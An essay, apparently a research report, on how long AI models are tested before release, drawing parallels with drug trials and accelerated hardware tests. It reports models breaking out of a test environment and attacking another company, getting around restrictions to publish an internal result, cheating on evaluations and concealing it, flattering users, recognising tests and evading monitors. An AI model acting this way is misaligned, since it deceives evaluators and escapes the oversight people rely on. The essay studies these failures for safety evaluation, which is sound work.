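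The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected figures from company documents and a survey. For three models, it gives the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release. For a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gives the date the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version, 22 September 2025, which was a week before Anthropic released the model.

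| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | six months | City AM |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | one week (METR) | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | days | The Decoder |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | first half of 2025 | three to five weeks (longest outside access) | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | more than five weeks (longest outside access) | Future of Life Institute |
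| GPT-5 | August 2025 | two to three weeks (longest outside access) | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | one week (UK AI Security Institute) | Future of Life Institute |

These figures measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 cover the whole testing effort, while the one week for GPT-4.5 is the time a single outside group had with the model. Where the table gives the longest access any evaluator had, others may have had much less. The Institute found no mention of outside safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Still, the figures show that outside testers usually have weeks at most.

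More recent documents describe the stages of testing more often than how long they lasted. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI warned that its next model might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. It released that model on 3 September, at most five weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model first had to pass a set of alignment tests, and then only some staff could use it for an initial period. OpenAI's account of that period does not give its length.

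Testing a model like this is itself risky, and a longer trial gives a dangerous model more chances to do harm. Fortune (2026) reports that weeks before the release, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training in response.

Developers also replace their models quickly. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. A company can test several models at once, so frequent releases don't limit the length of a test as they limit the length of a canary. But a test's result may soon be out of date. If a company replaces a model after two months, nobody will see a failure that takes three months of use to appear, and the next model may have the same fault.

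### What testers do with the time

An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change with use, so a longer testing period reveals late failures only if the individual runs are longer too. In November 2025 METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, the highest budget it had used, and found that the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million. With tasks like these, a team that has five weeks instead of one can do more runs, but each run is no longer than before.

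Testers need the extra weeks mostly to improve their tests and look for new dangers. In 2024, METR had ten days with OpenAI's o1 models, which was too little time to resolve all the fixable failures in its test runs, so it could not confidently say how capable the models were. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes a similar complaint about o3, which METR expected to score higher with more effort from the testers. GPT-4's testers reportedly took two months to uncover some of its dangers, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Later testers can reuse the checks that GPT-4's testers had to invent, so a shorter period may be enough to repeat them, but it leaves little time to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

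More testing time would not have solved METR's most recent problem, which was cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks ruled out. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it left them out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

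Testers can cope with the fast replacement of models by making one assessment cover future models too. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the past growth in time horizons by six months and took a value near the top of the plausible range. This gave a ceiling of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR judged that a model at that level would not be capable enough to pose either of the two dangers it was examining: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can survive on its own outside human control. If the projection holds, testers need only check that each new model is still on trend. But METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, and it could not rule out a sudden jump. GPT-5.6 Sol came out two months after the projection ended, and whether it was below the ceiling depends on how one counts its cheating.

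### Twenty business days in Europe

The European Union has come closest to setting an official minimum testing time. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must give evaluators enough time for the risk and the method, and the code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate in most cases.

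GPT-5's outside testers had less than four weeks (20 business days), and Grok 4's longest-serving testers had more. Length alone is weak evidence of quality, however, and xAI, which makes Grok, did not name its evaluators.

The four weeks have to cover designing the tests, fixing them, running them and analysing the results. If a team spends half the time on preparation and analysis, no single run can last longer than two weeks. Under the code, companies should also pay for "sufficiently long" runs, but the code does not define how long that is.

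Companies can skip outside evaluation if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. For the second exemption, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and the company must know of no change that would materially raise the risk. Most new flagship models are more capable than their predecessors, so they would not qualify. For other models, quick benchmarks are a poor way to tell whether the new model behaves differently on a long run.

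### A model built for long runs

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when some of the company's staff began using the model.

During limited, monitored use inside the company, an OpenAI model got around restrictions and took actions that its instructions did not allow. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this problem. In one case, the model tried for an hour before it succeeded in publishing a result that it should have shared only with staff. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle.

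Tests that were long enough for models that stopped early may end too soon for a model that keeps working. OpenAI found that many of its controls checked one action at a time, while some misconduct consisted of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It had noticed that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no further serious cases.

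OpenAI presents this as fairly good evidence for releasing models gradually, and it is. While the model had few users, staff found a failure that the tests had missed. But the account gives no number of runs, hours or incidents, so readers cannot tell how often the model misbehaved before the changes or how reassuring the weeks without incidents afterwards are. Replays can show only whether the safeguards catch failures that OpenAI already knows about, and because the model does not act the same way every time, some replays may have contained no failure to catch. Pausing access also did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other people had already seen it and built on it.

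### The update that users liked

OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models to produce more replies that score well. This update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the new scores probably favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

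The update then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without live users, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly looked for help that the model might give to malicious users.
- Expert staff talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery.
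- A small number of users tried the new version in a comparison with the old one, and they seemed to like it.

No test measured flattery directly. OpenAI had to choose between its experts' unease and the good results, and went with the results.

The user trial's measures were poorly suited to catching harms that appear late. OpenAI looked at thumbs up and down, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. The first two record how someone feels just after reading a reply. A person who is told that quitting their job is a brave decision may press thumbs-up at once and regret the decision months later, but the rating won't reflect that regret. Usage can rise because people have come to depend on the chatbot, so a harm can look like an improvement. OpenAI later acknowledged that it needed to account for how people's interactions with the model change over time, according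 to Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

The trial was also weak because OpenAI judged the model by its thumbs-up ratings, which it had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would score well in the tenth week as well as the first, so a longer trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

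The flattery was apparent within days. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days exposed a great many of them to the fault. A tester with a list of questions meant to invite flattery could have found it in an afternoon. Detecting the slower harms that OpenAI worried about, such as emotional reliance, would have required a longer trial and a different measurement.

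OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models and comment before launch.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot can also fail late within a single conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, OpenAI said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A year later OpenAI reported poorer memory for instructions in its long-running agent, which looks like a related problem.

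Tests with one question and one answer cannot detect failures that appear late. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic used simulated situations that often ran for many turns. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic said such tests were likely to catch behaviour that ordinary testing with real users would miss before release.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding because even a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up over many attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it.

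These attackers were trying to break the model, unlike a lonely or distressed person. OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is clear only from the whole conversation, and Astra improved on these too. In some of the tests, OpenAI added a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which is useful because someone who opens a new chat every day may never have a long one.

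Testers can produce a conversation of several hundred messages in an hour, so they can find safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer without running a trial for months. Learning how a person changes after talking to a chatbot every evening does take months, and testers are unlikely to learn it from simulated users.

### When a model recognises a test

Longer testing helps only if the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. METR had noted substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

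OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes between recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. OpenAI counts how often a model's written reasoning mentions how someone will grade or monitor it and, within those cases, how often the model acts on that thought in a way that undermines the test. The count covers only what the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating details, so the absence of such mentions is weak evidence that Astra wasn't thinking about being graded or monitored.

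In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of 1,000 runs as tests and none of the 1,000 shows a failure, only the other 590 or so are evidence about ordinary use. By the rule of three, the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, and testers could make up the difference with more runs. But this assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises the situations in which it would otherwise misbehave, perhaps because they look staged, more runs of the same kind would not reveal the misbehaviour.

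A model may be more likely to realize it is being tested during a longer run, because the run contains more clues. A model with a 10% chance of noticing something artificial in each hour of a test would do so within eight hours in 57% of runs, and within a full day in 92%. The last hours, which testers added to find late failures, would then be the least informative.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done, but it did so fairly openly, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

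That may well be a real improvement. OpenAI changed its training to achieve it, and the cases in which Astra escaped the company's monitors came largely from tests with instructions to evade them. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and a model could draw fewer flags either because it is better or because it is better at avoiding detection. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

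### Watching after release

Developers who monitor real use don't have to simulate it. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, with a system modelled on the one it uses for its own staff. This covers long runs that no tester thought to try, but Astra can sometimes evade monitors of this kind.

In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must also keep collecting information after release about what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and checks of reasoning hidden from users. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If the risk proves unacceptable, they may have to restrict the model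 or withdraw it. A company can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, such as two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). It is too early to tell how well they work. The code has no equivalent of the studies that drug regulators require, which have a planned number of patients and a completion date. A company could therefore meet its duties for years without anyone measuring a particular harm that develops slowly.

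Outside evaluators have also begun to stay longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whole companies, including their most capable unreleased models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to place assessors inside the company.

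This arrangement removes the fixed testing period. An evaluator who stays can watch the same model through training, internal use and release, and can ask about incidents from months earlier. The arrangement also gives evaluators more of the internal access that METR said it needed. The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report. METR said its conclusions had not changed, but asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

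## Can a short trial stand in for a long one?

Few developers can wait for a failure that takes a year to appear, so testers try to learn about it sooner. They can watch a measurement that changes before the failure occurs, speed up the process that causes it, extrapolate from a thousand cases to many thousands, or replay recorded situations with the new version. Each of these methods has sometimes worked and sometimes misled people.

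### Early markers

An early marker is a measurement that changes before the failure happens and so may predict it. Doctors testing an AIDS drug, for example, can count CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, in patients' blood instead of waiting for deaths. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, researchers choose markers that change sooner or more often than the outcome, or are easier to measure, which makes trials shorter and smaller.

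The memory gauge on the leaking server works the same way. The server loses 480 of its 8,000 MB on the first day, so the forecast is a crash at hour 400. This is right only if the leak stays steady and the server keeps working until its memory runs out. The fall also has to be large compared with the normal variation in memory use. If changes in traffic can shift the measured fall by 200 MB either way, the true leak on the first day is between 280 and 680 MB, so the crash could come anywhere from hour 282 to hour 686. After five days, the same 200 MB error leaves a range of only hour 369 to hour 436.

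Memory is a good marker because running out of it is what crashes the server. In medicine the connection is usually less direct. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a marker must do to replace the real outcome. His key condition, as *Informed decision‐making* presents it, is roughly:

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

Here λ is the hazard of the outcome at time *t*, *S* is the marker's history up to then, and *Z* is the treatment. Once analysts know a patient's marker history, knowing the treatment must not change their estimate of the hazard, so the marker must capture the drug's whole effect on the outcome. The marker must also predict the outcome, and a drug that changes the marker must change the outcome too.

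*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applied Prentice's criteria and three other methods to natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug. It found that relapses in the first year could fully stand in for lasting disability at two years. A one-year trial could then show a benefit that would otherwise take two years to show. But a marker that is valid for a drug's benefits can be useless for predicting its late harms. Relapses don't predict the brain infection that natalizumab can cause, which mostly appears after two years of treatment.

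### The heart drugs that improved their marker

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then assigned the patient at random to that drug or to a placebo.

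NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on these drugs as on placebo. A trial that lasted a few weeks and counted only extra heartbeats would have been a clear success.

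The drugs therefore failed Prentice's condition, because they raised the hazard of death while improving the marker. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can arise when the marker and the outcome share a cause, which Prentice's criteria do not take into account, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*. For instance, a scarred heart might produce both extra beats and sudden death. Suppressing the beats would not repair the scar, and the drug might add another risk.

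Other treatments have improved a marker while harming patients, as the drugs in CAST did. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists hormone replacement therapy, which improved blood fats but increased heart attacks, and fluoride treatment, which made bones denser but increased fractures. A marker can also fail to show harm. Liver enzymes misled the doctors of patients taking fialuridine by staying low as the patients' livers failed.

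Even a valid marker may not carry over to another drug or group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors generalized too far from CAST itself when they applied its warning to heart conditions the trial had not studied. Prentice's conditions are also hard to use, partly because checking them takes data on the real outcome, so researchers have to run long trials before they can trust short ones.

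Regulators sometimes accept a marker before anyone has done this. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can rely on a marker that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but must run a trial after approval to confirm the benefit (*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* describes the rule). This is reasonable for a serious disease if the company finishes the second trial.

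### Forecasting an agent town from its first week

Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could also predict what happens to a group of AI agents, because the broad outcomes of their simulated towns were settled within a week. But they drew this conclusion after seeing how the towns ended, and they report no forecast made on day seven and checked on day fifteen.

There was also less to forecast than it seems, because two of the five towns died out within the week, though the Claude agents' lies and most of the mixed town's deaths came later. Crime counts diverged early, but they do not predict survival. The Gemini town had the most crime and no deaths, while everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died despite almost no crime. Accounts also differ on when the Gemini town's trouble occurred. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study of rules in agent societies, places the town's conflict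 and destruction "towards the end", whereas Akkil and colleagues describe a nearly steady rise in crime.

Another problem is that each single-model town ran on a different model, so its first week may reveal little more than which model it used. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs of each set-up ended in broadly the same way. If so, someone who knew the model could forecast the outcome without watching the town. To show that the first week improves the forecast, researchers would need towns that run on the same model but end differently.

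Testing a forecasting rule would also require many new towns. If a rule were right about all five of five new towns, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%. To lower that limit to 10%, the rule would have to be right about 29 towns in a row. An agent's energy level looks like the most promising marker to try, though it would miss deaths by vote.

### Speeding up the wear

Manufacturers have used accelerated tests for decades. They expose products to more heat, voltage or load than customers would, record how soon units fail, and calculate how long they would last in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) describes many models that engineers have used successfully for this calculation. The engineers have to extrapolate from high stress to normal stress and from a short time to a long one. According to the review, they typically justify this, "correctly or incorrectly",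 with a physical theory or with experience of similar products.

For heat, engineers often use a formula named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius. It gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

acceleration factor = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test)]

The temperatures *T* are in kelvins, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. ReliaSoft's *Calculating Equivalent Acceleration Factors for Random Stresses* gives an example where *E* is 0.7 eV and the test runs at 150°C. If the part normally runs at 55°C, the acceleration factor is about 259, so two weeks in the oven represent ten years of use.

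A small error in *E* changes the acceleration factor a lot. If the true value is 0.6 eV, the factor is only 117, and the same two weeks represent four and a half years. Engineers can estimate *E* by running the test at two or more temperatures.

Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Suppose the part contains a glue with an activation energy of 1.2 eV that gives way after 100 hours at 150°C. At 55°C the glue would last about 157 years, so no customer would see it fail. But an engineer who sees every part break after 100 hours in the oven and assumes 0.7 eV would conclude that parts will fail after about three years of normal use. If a slower process limits the part to ten years, the test will miss it, because that process takes about 340 hours to break the part in the oven and the glue fails first. For some products, heat is the wrong stress to apply. ReliaWiki's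 *Arrhenius Relationship* gives the example of plasma-filled bulbs, which cold stresses more than heat does.

In drug research, a higher dose can make harm appear sooner, as heat can speed up failures in other tests. But high doses did not make fialuridine's damage appear early in mice, in dogs, or in the patient who took a large total dose over 28 days.

Software tests are easier to speed up because testers can often set the software's state directly. Before 2000, many companies moved the clocks on test machines forward to find programs that would mishandle the new date. If the maker of HPE's drives had set a test drive's counter to 32,760 hours, the drive would have failed eight hours later instead of after almost four years. Testers of the Patriot could have set its clock to 3.6 million tenths of a second, the count after 100 hours of running, and checked where the radar looked. A false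 date can also cause false alarms, such as expired licences that staff would have renewed by then.

Testers can also start with a reserve nearly empty. If they leave the leaking server only 400 MB of spare memory, it crashes after 20 hours, and they can see whether other machines take over its work. But a healthy program that fills a 500 MB cache and then stops growing would also crash in this test. The method also covers only the reserves that testers think of, and advancing a drive's counter leaves the drive new in every other way.

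### Starting an agent late in its run

Testers could do the same with AI agents by starting a run with little money or computing time left, with a nearly full context window (the text a model can process at once), or with a history of earlier work. Akkil and colleagues say the software behind Emergence World can impose a sudden shortage on a whole town, but they give no results from doing so.

An agent that has lost most of its money faces different conditions from one that started with little. A simulated vending business that begins with $100 has an empty machine and no history, while one that has dwindled to $100 may have unsold stock, an angry supplier and a long record of bad decisions. The time left in the run may also affect the risks an agent takes, so testers should vary the budget and the remaining time separately.

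A full context window is just as hard to fake. If testers pad it with irrelevant text, the padding may distract the model less than its own old plans would, or may be odd enough to confuse it in a way that real work would not.

The inherited history probably matters most. In the ChainSWE experiments, agents did far worse on later bugs when they had to build on their own earlier fixes instead of correct ones. Testers who start agents halfway through a project with correct code would therefore badly overestimate them. It is better to take the starting points from a long run by the same agent, saving its files, messages and budget at intervals and starting new copies from those saved states.

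Copying agents partway through a run saves a lot of time if testers care mainly about the last part. Fifty complete runs of 100 hours take 5,000 hours. Running five agents to hour 90 and then continuing each as ten copies gives fifty versions of the last ten hours in a total of 950 hours. However, copies from the same run share its earlier mistakes. If a failure stems from something the agent did in the first 90 hours, the fifty versions count as only five independent runs.

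### From a thousand queries to ninety thousand

A developer may test a chatbot on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the worst behaviour among a very large number of queries from a small test set. An ordinary test records whether a query produced a harmful answer, while this method estimates the probability that it would. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, an ordinary test will almost certainly count it as safe, but this method would take into account the 0.0001 probability of a harmful answer.

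The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
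4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to estimate the worst query among *n*.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

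Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 queries was to get a harmful answer. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error in the worst-query tests was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. In a related test, they forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries.

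To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found an efficient way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that ordinary testing needs.

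Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. They asked Phi-4, a small open model, how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. When the question used "belittle" instead, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000.

Their method requires access to a model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It searches in stages, each starting from the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour so far. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations, but the researchers generated their prompts artificially,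 so the estimates do not measure how often real users would get such answers.

Jones and colleagues' method has done worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that a test set can lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is that kind, a set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the line then describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecasts more accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

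None of these methods can forecast delayed failures from tests of early use. They treat all queries as draws from one unchanging pool, so they can predict what happens over more queries but not how behavior changes later. If a safeguard weakens only after 300 messages and the test set consists of opening messages, the scores will not reflect the change, however many queries the forecast covers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data from a small user trial can make the test queries more realistic but cannot account for changes over time. Testers could add long conversations to the test set so that the methods could treat late failures like other rare failures, but they would need a supply of realistic long conversations.

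### Replaying real conversations

Developers already have a supply of real conversations in the records of their older models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another AI model checks it for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release, and can later compare that forecast with the real rate.

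OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the company's GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across all the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among comparable cases in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13, while forecasts based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble before were right in only 7.

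A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, also did well. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It had a clearer advantage where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds in that group. These cases matter most for a release decision, though developers cannot know in advance which ones they are.

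Replay had its best and worst results on the same fault, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.1 had begun doing this, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic check of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do it, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher than predicted. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

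Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify various records by whether they came from a test. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the records from traditional tests.

Replay can still miss rare failures. In OpenAI's experiments, it could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. People may also use a new model in ways that old records do not contain.

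Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests, and it would be dangerous to let an untested model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original record and a copy of the code from that time. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using a coding agent. A model shown a real run and one simulated with this help did no better than chance at picking the real one.

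Because a replayed conversation keeps its history, replay can reach some late failures that a fresh test would miss. But the old model wrote that history and the new one adds only the final turn, so the test will not show small mistakes by the new model that build up over fifty replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, so this limit may matter little for ordinary chats. It probably matters more for agents, whose earlier mistakes can spoil their later work.

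Records of an older model's runs also end where that model stopped. OpenAI's long-running model worked for an hour to get around a restriction that had made earlier models give up. Replaying the earlier models' records might have caught the long-running model's first attempt, but not the hour of attempts that followed.

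## When should the trial end and the release go ahead?

None of these shortcuts catches every late failure, so someone has to choose between extending the trial and releasing a product that may still fail. Another month of trial makes an unexpected failure after release less likely, but it also delays a useful drug for patients or a repair for users.

### Weighing delay against risk

Let *q* be the chance that a product has a serious late failure, and *D* the extra loss if people discover it after full release instead of during the trial. Each week of delay costs *c*. If the failure exists, the trial reveals it at a rate of μ per week, so the chance that it is still hidden after *T* weeks is e^(−μ*T*). The expected cost of a trial of *T* weeks, including the risk that remains, is:

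*cT* + *qD* × e^(−μ*T*)

Each extra week adds *c* to the first term and takes about *qD*μ × e^(−μ*T*) off the second. It pays to continue while the saving is larger than the cost, so the best time to stop is when they are equal:

*c* = *qD*μ × e^(−μ*T*)

*T* = ln(*qD*μ/*c*) / μ

If *qD*μ is smaller than *c*, even the first week costs more than it saves, and the best trial length is zero. The table uses *q* = 0.1, *D* = 1,000 and *c* = 2, with money in, for example, thousands of dollars.

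| Weekly rate of discovery, μ | Best length | Cost of delay | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 weeks | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 18 weeks | 37 | 40 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0 weeks | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A trial that would find the failure quickly can end early. As discovery gets slower, the best trial length rises to about 18 weeks and then falls to zero. At a discovery rate of 0.01, the first week of waiting adds a loss of 2 from delay and lowers the expected loss from the failure by only about 1.

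A product can be unsafe to release even when its best trial length is zero. The product in the last row is the riskiest of the three, because the trial is too slow to remove much of the danger. The formula also assumes that the product will be released. If the product is worth 2 a week to its users, it has to stay in use for 50 weeks to make up for an expected loss of 100, so if a replacement is due in six months, it is better not to release it. Otherwise the team needs protection other than waiting, such as a limit on the number of users or a design without the weak part. A better test would help most. If a memory gauge raised μ from 0.01 to 0.5, the total cost would fall from 100 to 17.

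In practice, *q* and *D* are guesses, and a bad guess matters much more in a slow trial than in a fast one. Doubling *q* adds 14 weeks to the trial when μ is 0.05, but only 1.4 weeks when μ is 0.5.

### When nothing shows before a certain date

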